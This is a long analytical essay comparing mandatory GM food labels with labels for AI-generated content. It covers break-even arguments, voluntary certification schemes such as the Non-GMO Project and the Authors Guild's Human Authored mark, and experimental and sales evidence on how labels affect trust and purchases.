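The formula separates people who have good reason to switch from people who are mistaken. Much of the dispute over GM labels is about how many people are in each group. The best-known critic of the labels is Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

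Sunstein's *On Mandatory Labeling, with Special Reference to Genetically Modified Foods* describes four ways US agencies deal with the benefits of a label. They may say the benefits can't be quantified, predict particular results such as better health or money saved, or estimate how much consumers would pay for the information. They may also carry out a break-even analysis, in which they calculate how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs and judge whether that is plausible. The 3.3% figure in the example comes from a break-even analysis.

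Sunstein thinks willingness to pay is the best measure in principle, but that break-even analysis is sometimes all an agency can manage, and the least it should do. One problem with willingness to pay is that it is hard to measure reliably. Adalja and colleagues note that, across many studies, people have said or shown in experiments that they would pay on average over 40% more for non-GM food than for GM food. But the estimates vary widely, and one review of 51 studies attributed most of the variation to how the researchers had asked.

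The deeper problem is that people may be willing to pay for a label because they have their facts wrong. Sunstein argues that labels on GM food bring shoppers no health benefit, since the prevailing scientific view, with some qualifications, is that it poses no serious risk to health or the environment. Many, though not all, of the people who would pay for the label want it because they believe otherwise. In his view, helping them act on that belief doesn't make them better off, because they pay more, or give up a product they like, to avoid a danger that does not exist. The label may also spread the mistake, since shoppers could reasonably assume the government would not require a label on something harmless.

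In the formula, this moves people from s to m. In the example, 10% of buyers switched for good reasons and 5% by mistake. If those shares were reversed, the net value would be zero.

Mistaken beliefs are common. Adalja and colleagues cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 49% of US adults thought GM food was less healthy than other food. But Sunstein's argument also requires these beliefs to be the main reason people want labels, and the evidence for that is less clear. Extra information had little effect on the Grenoble bidders, perhaps because their objection was not about the facts.

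The most promising reply to Sunstein is that people have reasons other than health for avoiding GM food. They may dislike the control that seed companies have over farmers, worry about biodiversity, or have a religious or moral objection to altering genes. Sunstein accepts that some of these are intelligible commitments, and a shopper who acts on one has made no error about health. It is unclear how many such shoppers there are. In the illustrative example, the label would break even if only about a fifth of the 16% of Americans who said in 2016 that they cared deeply about GM food had reasons of this kind. Widespread ignorance therefore doesn't defeat the case for a label, although the example doesn't estimate how many people have these reasons.

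Others reply that the science could be wrong, and that a small chance of irreversible harm justifies precautions. Sunstein agrees that this would be a good argument if the risk were small or uncertain, but says that many scientists have concluded it is essentially zero. Even if they are too confident, a label seems a strange response to the worst possible harms, because a crop that might damage an ecosystem would do so in the field, whether or not shoppers can read about it on the packet. Uncertainty about health is a better argument for labels, because each shopper can choose how cautious to be about what she eats.

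A third reply appeals to respect for people's choices. *Labeling GM Foods* (2016), an essay published by a Harvard law journal, describes the popular argument against labels as the claim that GM food is generally safe and labels would lead consumers to think it is not, so the government should not require them. The essay responds by appealing to democracy and autonomy, and calls it puzzling that members of Congress wanted to override state labelling laws without replacing them with a national requirement.

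The popular argument against labelling depends on the unstated premise that a government should withhold a true fact because people may draw a false conclusion from it. Few people would accept that as a general rule. Officials could instead correct the false conclusion, for example by printing the regulator's view on safety beside the label. But respect for choice is a stronger reason to let sellers label than to force them to. A shopper who can buy reliably certified non-GM food already has a choice, and the majority in favour of GM labels is not much larger than the majority in favour of DNA labels.

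Sunstein's objection is weaker against labels on AI-generated songs than against labels on AI-generated news. A fan who wants to hear a person sing has not made a factual mistake, and neither has a subscriber who wants her money to go to musicians. But a reader who sees an AI label on a news article may wrongly assume that nobody checked it and dismiss an accurate report.

### Whether sellers would disclose without a law

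If buyers value a fact, sellers may reveal it voluntarily. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how far this can go, a result economists now call unravelling.

Imagine five albums whose makers did 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the work themselves and used AI for the rest. Listeners will pay more for human work, and although they cannot see the percentages, they would believe a certificate. If no album has one, listeners treat each as average, which means 50% human. The maker of the entirely human album can earn more by certifying it. The average of the other four then falls to 37.5%, so the maker of the 75% album also gains by certifying, which lowers the average to 25%. This continues until only the album made entirely by AI has no certificate. Listeners can then infer that an album without a certificate was made entirely by AI, so a compulsory label would tell them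 nothing new.

*Should the United States Regulate Mandatory Labeling for Genetically Modified Foods?* applies a similar idea to GM food. In its model, voluntary labelling leaves people better off than compulsory labelling if consumers read the signals in each market correctly. That means assuming that unlabelled food is probably GM under a voluntary system and probably not GM under a compulsory one. In the paper's experiment, people behaved as if they could do this.

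However, participants in an experiment have reason to think about what an unlabelled packet means, while shoppers often don't. Americans who did not know that shops sold GM food could not infer anything from a missing non-GMO label. If buyers ignore missing information, sellers lose nothing by leaving out unfavourable facts.

Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. A novelist whose readers would pay only slightly more for proof that she wrote her own book will not buy an expensive certificate, so readers cannot tell from a missing certificate whether a person or a machine wrote a novel. Each further step in the album example happens only if makers think the certificate is worth its price.

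Buyers must also believe the claim, and sellers must know whether it is true. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* examines the Authenticity Initiative, which gives authors a seal in return for $50 a year and a pledge not to use AI-generated content. The post questions whether a promise amounts to certification, and describes a cover artist who falsely swore that a picture had involved no AI. An author who bought such a cover could break the pledge without knowing it.

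### Non-GMO seals and human-made certificates

Food has a much more developed market in absence labels than books or music. The largest American scheme is the Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that licenses a butterfly seal. It puts annual sales of its more than 66,000 verified products at about $48.9 billion.

Four independent companies check whether products meet the Non-GMO Project's standard. They require ongoing tests of major ingredients from high-risk crops such as maize and soy while the DNA is still intact, and use records to trace the ingredients from there. Products come up for renewal every year. According to Non-GMO Report's *Non-GMO Project*, the limit for GM material in food is 0.9%, the same as the EU's threshold for accidental traces. The Project avoids the phrase "GMO free" because it thinks contamination makes the claim indefensible.

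In some respects the seal gives shoppers more information than the American mandate. Verified soybean oil comes from beans that met the standard before refining, while the 2018 federal rule let many refined oils go unlabelled. The Project also requires tests on high-risk animal feed, so the seal on meat and milk reflects what the animals ate. The Vermont and EU mandates left those products out.

Brands pay for all this, and the cost per item is highest for small ones. Where Food Comes From is one of the four checking companies, and its price list, *Non-GMO Project Pricing* (2025), starts at $1,250 for up to five products. It adds a one-off application fee of $250, $50 for each high-risk ingredient and the Project's own fee of $115 per product. A firm whose only product is maize tortilla chips would pay $1,665 in its first year, which is 83 cents a bag if it sells 2,000 bags and less than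 a fifth of a cent if it sells a million. Any site visit would cost another $1,500 plus travel.

Another of the four companies, NSF (2026), charges $2,360 a year for up to five food products, with a discount of up to 10% for small businesses. A third, SCS (2025), requires participants to arrange and pay for any tests themselves. Small producers may therefore go without the seal even if they use only non-GM ingredients, and their customers cannot tell them apart from producers who use GM crops.

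Brands pass the fees for a voluntary seal on to the shoppers who care about it, whereas a mandate makes everybody pay, including the 97% in the break-even example who get nothing in return. But the voluntary arrangement creates awkward incentives. Brands choose which company checks them, and each company sets its own prices and presumably wants to keep its clients. The Project depends mainly on brands' fees and spends part of them on teaching the public about GMOs, so it gains if shoppers worry. SCS also offers 25% off for products with a single low-risk ingredient. A seal on food that is very unlikely to have a GM version gives shoppers almost no information, and could make them think the unsealed packet next to it is GM.

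Certificates for human-made books work differently, because no laboratory test can show who wrote a paragraph. The Authors Guild, which represents US writers, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025 and opened it to non-members in March 2026. By then, over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

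Authors certify their own books by promising in a licence agreement that people wrote the text, and the Guild issues a registration number that readers can look up. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* explains that the Guild does not vet the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. The Guild does check authors' identities and limits how many new titles each can register in a year. Books may contain trivial amounts of AI text, including corrections by a spelling or grammar checker, and authors may use AI for brainstorming or an outline if none of its wording ends up in the book.

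The Guild objects to the suggestion that this is an honour system. It argues that publishers don't verify an author's claim to have written an original book either, and rely on the author's legal liability if the claim is false. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a publisher who discovers a fraud knows the author and can enforce a contract, while a reader can do little more than report a suspicion to the Guild.

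Cheating would then be hard to detect and expensive to punish. Members pay nothing extra for certification, and non-members pay $10 a title. These fees help cover costs such as monitoring and legal action, which the Guild expects to easily reach six figures. Raising even $100,000 from non-members would take 10,000 titles, twice as many as members had certified by March 2026.

The British Society of Authors launched a sister scheme in March 2026. By September, the scheme had registered more than 2,000 books from over 1,400 authors, but it did not yet admit non-members or illustrated works (Dillon, 2026, *Human Authored*). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. One of the first questions was how the union would verify honest use, according to *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter post by one of the people behind the launch.

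Books by People, a British start-up, checks more than the writers' organisations do, and its method is closer to the Non-GMO Project's. Publishers must register and be interviewed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*, and the scheme then examines each book's manuscript history and rights agreements and analyses the writing. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026) reports that five publishers had joined by October and that the first certified books were due by the end of the year. It also warns that the mark's registration with the UK Intellectual Property Office does not mean the state has inspected each book. The scheme seems to leave out authors whose publishers have not joined, probably including most who publish their own work.

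These schemes have certified a few thousand books, so nearly all human-written books have no certificate, and the lack of one is not evidence that AI wrote a book. Readers who care are much less well served than American shoppers who avoid GM food, so a compulsory AI label on books would add more than a compulsory GM label on food. The Authors Guild sees its certificate as a stopgap for writers, and since 2023 it has campaigned for a law requiring disclosure of AI-generated content.

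## How labels change what people think of the labelled item

The break-even calculation used an invented figure for how many buyers a label misleads. Experiments on labelled items can help estimate that number. Typically, everybody judges the same apple, article or advertisement, but only some people see a label saying how it was made. If those people rate it lower, the difference in ratings is a label penalty, which food researchers often call stigma.

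Some people think less of an item because they dislike what the label discloses. A shopper may object to genetic modification, for example, or a listener may want to hear a person sing. Others have no view about that information but, as Sunstein fears, infer that the item is dangerous because the government requires the label.

Another hypothesis is that labels have the opposite effect and reassure people. People tend to fear a risk less when they can choose whether to take it, and they may trust a seller more for being open. Compulsory labels could therefore make the public calmer, even if most shoppers keep buying the same products.

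These explanations predict different things. If people dislike the fact the label discloses, the penalty should be much the same whether the seller volunteered the label or the law required it. If they infer danger from the label, the penalty should be larger when the label is compulsory, and people should become more worried about the technology in general. If labels give them a sense of control, they should become less worried.

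### Whether a compulsory GM label signals danger

Oren Bar-Gill, David Schkade and Sunstein built a mathematical model of how consumers infer danger from mandatory disclosure. A consumer has a rough idea of how likely an ingredient is to be harmful, then learns that the government requires its disclosure. Her reaction depends on how certain she was beforehand, how good she thinks the government's information is, and why she thinks it required disclosure.

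Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that an ingredient is harmful and that government scientists are right 90% of the time. Out of 100 such ingredients, 20 would be harmful and the scientists would catch 18 of them, but they would also wrongly condemn 8 of the 80 harmless ones. If officials label only what the scientists condemn, 18 of the 26 labelled ingredients are harmful, so on seeing a label she should raise her estimate to 69%. If officials would require the label whatever the scientists found, she learns nothing from it and should stay at 20%. If she thought the two policies equally likely before seeing the label, she should move to about 30%.

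The three researchers tested the idea online on 1,675 American volunteers. Some read about GM ingredients and others about Z25, a fictional preservative. Each participant learned that the government had either taken no action, required a disclosure or required a warning. The researchers told some participants the reason for the government's decision and asked others to pick one. The possible reasons were new research on safety, political pressure and the public's right to know. Everyone then rated the ingredient's risk from 0 to 100.

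A required disclosure or warning raised the perceived risk of Z25 when participants attributed it to new research, but not when they attributed it to political pressure. For GM ingredients, attributing it to political pressure slightly lowered the perceived risk. A right to know should not imply danger, but attributing the requirement to it raised the perceived risk of Z25 about as much as new research did. Perhaps people suspect that governments invoke a right to know only when there is something to worry about.

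The number of people who draw a false inference depends on how many misunderstand why a label is required. When asked to explain the GM disclosure rule, 16% of participants chose new research as the reason, although the American law was not based on any finding of harm. Another 38% chose the right to know. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein add the two groups together and suggest that up to 54% of consumers may be drawing a false inference.

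The 54% looks too high. When the researchers compared people's risk estimates before and after the news, a required GM disclosure did not significantly raise the estimates of those who cited a right to know. Part of the gap between disclosure and no disclosure came from people who felt reassured when the government did nothing. The 16% is a safer figure, but it still comes from people who rated the risk just after reading about a government decision, whereas a shopper sees a line of small print.

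Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk looked for the same inference in people who saw labels. Lusk, an agricultural economist, had argued that compulsory GM labels would alarm the public. He describes the two experiments in Lusk (2014), in *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*

In one experiment, people made a series of choices between apples. One group saw labels saying that some apples contained GM material, and another saw labels saying that some did not. A control group saw no mention of GM, only a decoy fact about ripening with ethylene, a plant hormone that the fruit trade uses routinely. Afterwards everyone answered questions about how safe GM food was and how much it worried them. The groups showed no consistent difference in concern.

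In the other experiment, people clicked on the parts of a Cheerios box they found most and least appealing. Half saw a box with "partially produced with genetic engineering" in small print at the bottom. They noticed the words and disliked them, but they were no more worried about GM food afterwards than people who saw the ordinary box.

Both results suggest that people dislike the fact a label discloses, rather than inferring danger from the label. The New York Times went further and cited the research as evidence that labels do no harm. Lusk, in *NYT Editorial on My Food Policy Study*, replied that the labels had not made people more concerned than they already were, a narrower finding. People who already dislike GM food can avoid it once they see a label, so sellers may lose money even if nobody's opinion has changed.

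In the apple choices, people would pay more than twice as much to avoid GM apples when the labels said "contains" as when they said "does not contain". People may give bad news more weight than good news, and the wording also affects what they assume about the unlabelled apples. The control group would pay as much to avoid ethylene, which hardly anyone campaigns against, as other people would pay to avoid GM. Naming almost any unfamiliar process on a label seems to be enough to make people wary of it, even without government involvement. A notice about AI presumably has some of the same effect.

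Costanigro and Lusk had only about 200 people in each group, so they could have missed a small rise in concern. They also point out that researchers cannot reproduce the news coverage and official authority that come with a law. In an earlier mail survey, Lusk and Rozan found that people who believed the United States already required GM labels were more likely to think GM food unsafe (reported in Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak, 2018, *How consumers use mandatory genetic engineering (GE) labels*). But the link could run the other way, since people who think a food is dangerous may well assume that the government requires a label on it.

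### What happened to opinion in Vermont

Vermont's brief mandate made it possible to test the effect of labels under a real law. Jane Kolodinsky, an economist at the University of Vermont, had been surveying Vermonters by phone and found signs that opposition to GM food fell after the labels appeared. Lusk was running a national online survey over the same period. In *GMO labels*, he writes that he doubted her result when he heard her present it, and that the two argued about its robustness before agreeing to pool their data.

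*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) examines Vermont's labelling law using 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys. It uses difference-in-differences, which here means comparing the change in opposition in Vermont with the change over the same period in the rest of the country. The method assumes that, without the law, opposition in Vermont would have changed as it did elsewhere. Kolodinsky and Lusk concluded that labelling had reduced opposition to genetically engineered food by 19%.

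On both scales, 5 is the most hostile answer. The labels arrived between the third and fourth rounds:

| Survey round | Vermont: opposition to GM food | Rest of the US: concern about GM food |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Vermont's average fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27, so the gap narrowed by 0.28 points. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other characteristics, the estimated narrowing was similar, at 0.26 points.

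The 19% comes from another version of the calculation, which gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate trends over time and produces an estimate of −0.59. Kolodinsky and Lusk added the trends in case opposition in Vermont had already been falling faster than concern elsewhere, but opposition there had been rising. The model therefore compares the later surveys with a projection in which opposition keeps rising, which doubles the apparent effect.

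The percentage is shaky too. Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19% by dividing 0.59 by 3.08, the model's estimate for Vermont with labels. Dividing by 3.67, its estimate for Vermont without labels, gives 16%. Percentages also mean little on a scale that starts at 1, since numbering the answers from 0 to 4 would turn the same change into 22%. The simple estimate of −0.28 is a fall of about 7% on the original scale.

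Even the simple estimate depends heavily on the March 2016 survey. Without it, the estimate shrinks to about −0.15. Between March 2014 and March 2017, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.03 and concern elsewhere did not change. Between March 2015 and March 2017, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.06 but concern elsewhere fell by 0.15, so Vermont did slightly worse. Only the comparison with March 2016 shows a clear improvement, of 0.32.

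If the labels reduced opposition to GM food, the effect seems to have worn off within a year. Opposition may have risen to its March 2016 peak because people were hearing about the coming law, then fallen once the labels turned out to be dull, which would support labelling. Kolodinsky and Lusk note that Vermont had no ballot campaign, and that as many Vermonters came across information about GM food after the labels appeared as before. But by March 2017 opposition had climbed back to its 2014 level, although some packets were still labelled.

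The comparison has two further problems. First, the surveys asked different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of GM organisms in the food supply, while other Americans said how concerned they were that GM food would pose a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. The method cancels out any constant difference between the questions, but it assumes that the answers would have moved in parallel without the labels. Someone might oppose GM food less because companies had stopped hiding it, but still worry as much about her health. Second, some national brands had put GM labels on their food across the country, so people outside Vermont could have seen them too.

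Kolodinsky, Morris and Pazuniak used 942 of the Vermont interviews from after the law took effect, and nearly a third of those respondents remembered seeing a label. If only those who remembered a label changed their minds, their views would have had to shift by an average of about 0.9 points to produce the simple estimate, and nearly two points to produce the headline one, on a scale that spans four points. Some of the reassurance could have come from knowing about the law, but it is hard to believe that so little contact with labels caused so large a change.

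The interviews are more useful on the danger inference. Among people who had seen a label, about half said that it had helped them act on a view they already held, nearly always to avoid GM food. Another 13% said that it had shaped their view. Just under half of that group used the label to avoid GM food, which comes to about 6% of everyone who noticed one. The illustrative calculation assumed that a label would mislead 5% of those who read it, so the assumption was about right, if people can tell what changed their minds. (Some of the 6% may also have had good reasons.)

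Nobody knows why opposition fell in Vermont, if it did. Kolodinsky offered two guesses in The Counter's *In Vermont, opposition to GMOs fell by almost 20 percent*. Shoppers may have liked being able to decide for themselves, or they may have reasoned that a government would ban unsafe food rather than just label it. The second guess reverses Sunstein's inference and is at least as sensible, since governments usually ban dangerous food. Lusk stresses that the finding is that people became less opposed, which is not the same as becoming supportive. The Institute of Food Technologists' summary, *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*, blurred that distinction slightly by saying that labels may improve consumers' support.

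The Vermont data make it unlikely that compulsory labels cause a scare, because a large rise in opposition would have shown up in at least one of the comparisons. They do not establish that labels reassure people.

### What AI labels do to trust and ratings

The evidence on AI labels is newer and comes almost entirely from experiments. The largest set, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, includes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This is a loss of trust in the person who discloses AI use rather than in a product.

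*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews earlier work in which trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This is evidence against the idea that people infer danger from the requirement to disclose. Any trust people gained by volunteering the information was too small to offset the trust they lost by revealing it.

Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* attributes the loss of trust when someone discloses using AI to a sense that the person has broken a norm. For example, if a human resources manager says that she shortlisted job candidates with ChatGPT, her colleagues may think that this is not how hiring normally works, that she has put in less effort, and that the choices no longer reflect her own judgment. In written interviews, people raised all three concerns without being prompted by any talk of danger, and in a follow-up experiment the three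 perceptions together accounted for the fall in trust. People disliked the use of AI itself, or what it suggested about the person.

Hiding the use of AI is risky because people who are caught lose even more trust than those who admit it, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

The best sample for published content comes from Britain. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024, recruiting from randomly chosen addresses instead of using online volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report.

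The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the scale's range, and lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on worry about online misinformation in general.

Labels had even less effect in an American experiment. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes how researchers showed more than 1,500 people an argument on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels changed what participants believed about the author, so participants had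 clearly read them. But the labels made no significant difference to how far the argument swayed people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it.

The research company MediaScience has given advertisers similar reassurance, after showing video advertisements to 900 Americans. TV Technology's *Study* describes four kinds of notice: a text label for the first three seconds, for the next three, or throughout, and an icon throughout. Compared with no notice, none significantly affected liking for the advertisement, attitude to the brand or choice of brand.

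MediaScience ran the test with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that MediaScience developed. TV Technology names no outside funder, so MediaScience seems to have paid for the work itself, and it stands to gain if advertisers stop worrying about AI labels. The result could still be right, but the sample was also small for the purpose. If the 900 people were split evenly over the five versions, only 180 saw each one. The score for remembering the advertisement was 36 without a notice and 49 with text throughout. MediaScience did not count this difference as significant, so it might have missed a fall of the same size too.

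Laboratory work on advertisements suggests the opposite. In *The Cost of Transparency*, a short paper on early-stage research, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes, facial expressions and skin responses while they looked at image and video advertisements. Labels caught people's attention early and drew it away from the product. Attitudes to the advertisement worsened more when the label's wording suggested more automation, and when the label came before the advertisement rather than during or after it.

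### Why the results differ

Neither of the two experiments on policy writing found any effect on support for the policy, but the British label lowered perceived accuracy and the American ones did not. A reader can weigh an argument for paying college athletes on its merits but has to take the facts in a news report largely on trust, which would explain the difference. The American groups were also much smaller, at roughly 500 people against 1,900, so that experiment was more likely to miss a drop as small as the British one. Other work on news agrees with the British result. Two experiments in 2022 found that people believed news less if they thought AI had written it, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*.

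The wording of a label also affects how people react. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, while "generated by ChatGPT" names a product that many British readers in 2024 had barely heard of. People tend to assume that a headline labelled "AI-generated" was produced entirely by a machine. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that this assumption explained much of readers' scepticism, which extended to true headlines and to headlines written by people. The stated reason for using AI can change the reaction too. In an experiment that LeeYouk summarises, readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said that they protected someone's privacy than when it said that they saved money, although real photographs still got the best response.

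The first evidence on longer, more precise notices is discouraging. Puttur Venkatraj, Kusters and colleagues (2026) gave a very small sample of 40 participants news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. LeeYouk reports that detailed news disclosures, covering human oversight and accountability as well as the use of AI, led readers to check sources more but trust the news less and subscribe less often, even though they said they preferred the detail. A long explanation may keep AI in the reader's mind for longer.

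A label also has no effect on people who don't notice it. In the MediaScience test, text shown throughout the advertisement raised awareness that AI had made it by 36%, and text shown in the first three seconds raised it by 28%. The icon was the least effective, although 42% of respondents said they liked it best. A regulator who chose the icon for its popularity would get a small label penalty partly because fewer viewers had taken in the message. In the laboratory, by contrast, each participant saw several versions of the notice, which made it hard to miss and made it easy to guess what the researchers were studying.

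The least obvious source of disagreement is what people believe about items without a label. Researchers measure the penalty by comparing a labelled item with an unlabelled one, whose viewers have their own ideas about who made it. The label adds little if viewers already suspect AI, but it can shock those who assume a person made the item.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and described some of them as AI-written. The description lowered trust when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, but made no difference when they believed all the profiles came from the same source. A label's effect therefore depends on what surrounds it, and an experiment with a single article can't reproduce a feed in which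 only some posts are labelled.

People can strongly assume that a human made an unlabelled picture, especially if it is their favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, and named their favourite. People said their favourite was human-made 77% of the time, whereas other respondents said so of the same pictures 55% of the time. Even after allowing for differences between people and between pictures, a picture was 22 percentage points more likely to be judged human-made if it was the respondent's favourite. Whether AI had made the picture did not affect this gap.

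This suggests that an accurate label would most disappoint people who love the work, because they would learn that they had been wrong about a picture they had picked as the best of 50. Experiments that show each participant a song or picture chosen by someone else may therefore underestimate that disappointment. As more people come to suspect everything they see online, ratings of unlabelled items could also fall, which would shrink the measured penalty without anyone becoming fonder of AI.

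### Prejudice or preference

Marking down an identical item because of its label is sometimes prejudice, depending on what people are rating. A listener who enjoys a song less after learning that no one sang it has not made an error, because there is no correct amount of enjoyment. People value the effort behind a work and the connection with its maker, and both are part of the work's history. A forged painting loses value for the same reason, even if no gallery visitor can tell it is forged.

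The picture test supports this view up to a point. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion, so their objection can't be mainly to how AI pictures look. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people rated labelled works lower even though they said they could not tell them from human ones, so the lower ratings reflected concern about where the works came from.

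It is harder to defend someone who calls a picture less beautiful, or a poem less rhythmic, because of its author. The label has changed their view of qualities they could judge for themselves. In an experiment on poetry that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, readers who did not know who had written the poems rated the AI-written ones higher than the human ones. A reader who said that AI poems were badly written would have been wrong about those poems, whatever their reasons for wanting a human poet.

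Accuracy is different because there is a right answer and the reader usually can't check it. Someone who knows that AI systems make things up may reasonably trust an AI article less before checking it, just as she might trust a newspaper with a poor record less. This becomes prejudice only if her trust falls by more than the error rate justifies. Researchers would have to compare the drop in trust with how often AI-written and human-written articles are wrong. The drop in the British experiment, four per cent of the scale, doesn't look excessive, but the experiment used one article and was not designed to make that comparison.

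But part of that penalty came from unfamiliarity. Before the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short text explaining what generative AI was and that news organisations had begun to use it. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but the penalty shrank by 0.16 points, which implies a fall from roughly a quarter of a point to less than a tenth. The text contained no evidence that AI was accurate, so it can hardly have corrected a factual error, and it more likely made AI seem ordinary. At the time, 53% of the people who read the text had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, and far fewer people would say so now.

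The same may happen to some of the distrust that Schilke and Reimann found at work. If colleagues object because using AI is unusual, they should object less as it becomes normal, and according to surveys, between 20% and 40% of Americans already use it regularly at work. They could well keep objecting that a person who uses AI has made less effort or let a machine make her judgements, since this will often be true.

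People make the clearest mistakes when they apply a fact about one thing to another. LeeYouk describes an experiment with generated images in which labels made viewers less likely to believe false claims, as intended, but also more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled images. A publisher can use an AI picture beside a correct report, so the picture's origin is not evidence against the report. Readers make the same mistake when they judge a whole text by the label "AI-generated" although AI only tidied the grammar. A label that specifies which part AI made would at least give readers a chance to avoid this mistake, although the 40-person experiment on news suggests that they may still trust the whole piece less.

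## What buyers do when labels appear

If shoppers did what they tell researchers they would do, sales or prices of GM food would fall sharply once labels identified it. Adalja and colleagues cite a 40% premium for non-GM food, based on reviews by Lusk and others (2005) and Dannenberg and others (2009). *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) gives the average in Lusk's review as about 26%. A premium of either size would imply such a fall.

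Supermarket sales cast doubt on this prediction. Between 2012 and 2017, American breakfast cereals with the Non-GMO Project's seal cost about 20% more per ounce than GM cereals from the three largest manufacturers, and made up only 2% to 4% of the cereal sold. The sealed cereals differed in other ways too, and many shoppers may not have known what the seal meant. Still, it is hard to see why so few people paid the extra 20%, unless a small minority accounts for most of the 40%.

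### Breakfast cereal in Vermont

Adalja and colleagues used sales records from 10,456 grocery stores to separate the effect of a label from the effect of a long public argument about it.

The researchers measured public debate over GMOs by how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO". Searches jumped whenever a state voted on a labelling bill, whether or not it passed. Over the same years, 55 new cereals with the non-GMO seal reached 9,590 stores. Soon after launch, the same cereal had a larger market share in the places and months where people searched more. Prices and product ranges did not change with search volume, and searches a year later did not predict sales, so lower prices and a lasting local taste for such food are unlikely explanations.

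The published version of *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023) attributes 36% of the uptake of new non-GMO products to differences in awareness. The 2021 draft put the proportion at about a third, but its calculation looks wrong. An average level of interest added 0.16 percentage points of market share, and the draft divides this by the sum of 0.16 and the new cereals' average share, 0.30. That average seems to include the effect of interest already, in which case the proportion is just over half. Another estimate in the draft avoids this problem. It covers 17 cereals that arrived while states were debating labels and won an average share of 0.65%. The model predicts that they would have won 0.46% if interest had stayed at its usual level.

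To estimate what Vermonters would have bought without their law, the researchers looked to Maine, which had passed a similar law that never took effect. They built a "synthetic Vermont", a weighted mix of Maine counties whose cereal sales, prices and product ranges had closely followed Vermont's up to April 2013. From May 2013, when Vermont's House passed the labelling bill, until March 2016, before any compulsory label appeared, the non-GMO share of cereal sales rose by 1.55 percentage points more in the real Vermont than in the synthetic one. The share also rose more on Vermont's side of the three media markets that cross the state border.

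Cereal sales showed no clear further change when the labels appeared. Adalja and colleagues compared the six months from July 2016 with the five months before. Relative to synthetic Vermont, the GM share of cereal sales rose by 1.7 points and the non-GMO share fell by 0.6 points. Labelling's opponents had feared the opposite, and both changes are small enough to be chance. The margin of error allows for a fall of two or three points in the GM share, which averaged about 80% in states that had debated labelling, but not for a reaction close to what the hypothetical studies predict.

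One weakness of the null result, which also affects the Vermont opinion surveys, is that national brands' labels could have reached people in other states, in this case shoppers in Maine. The comparison would then miss any fall in sales that the two states shared and measure only the extra reaction of Vermonters, who had heard more about the law. Adalja and colleagues partly address this by comparing Vermont with itself before and after labelling, and again find no change.

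The other weakness is that some boxes may have had no label. The researchers relied on company announcements to decide which cereals carried one from April 2016. Thomas and colleagues report that store visits found no GM labels on Kellogg's products as late as November 2018, and only inconsistent labelling by General Mills. Kellogg's and General Mills are two of the three manufacturers in the cereal study. If the visits were representative, many of the labels were missing, so shoppers could not have reacted to them.

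### Soup and the disagreement between studies

Other economists have used checkout data from Vermont, with different products and comparison states. Pazuniak (2018), in *Do Labels Make A Difference*, compared Vermont with Oregon and found no short-term change in the price of GM products or the quantity sold. Thomas and colleagues point out that the non-GM products in this comparison had neither a non-GMO nor an organic label, so the comparison could not show whether shoppers had switched to products with those labels.

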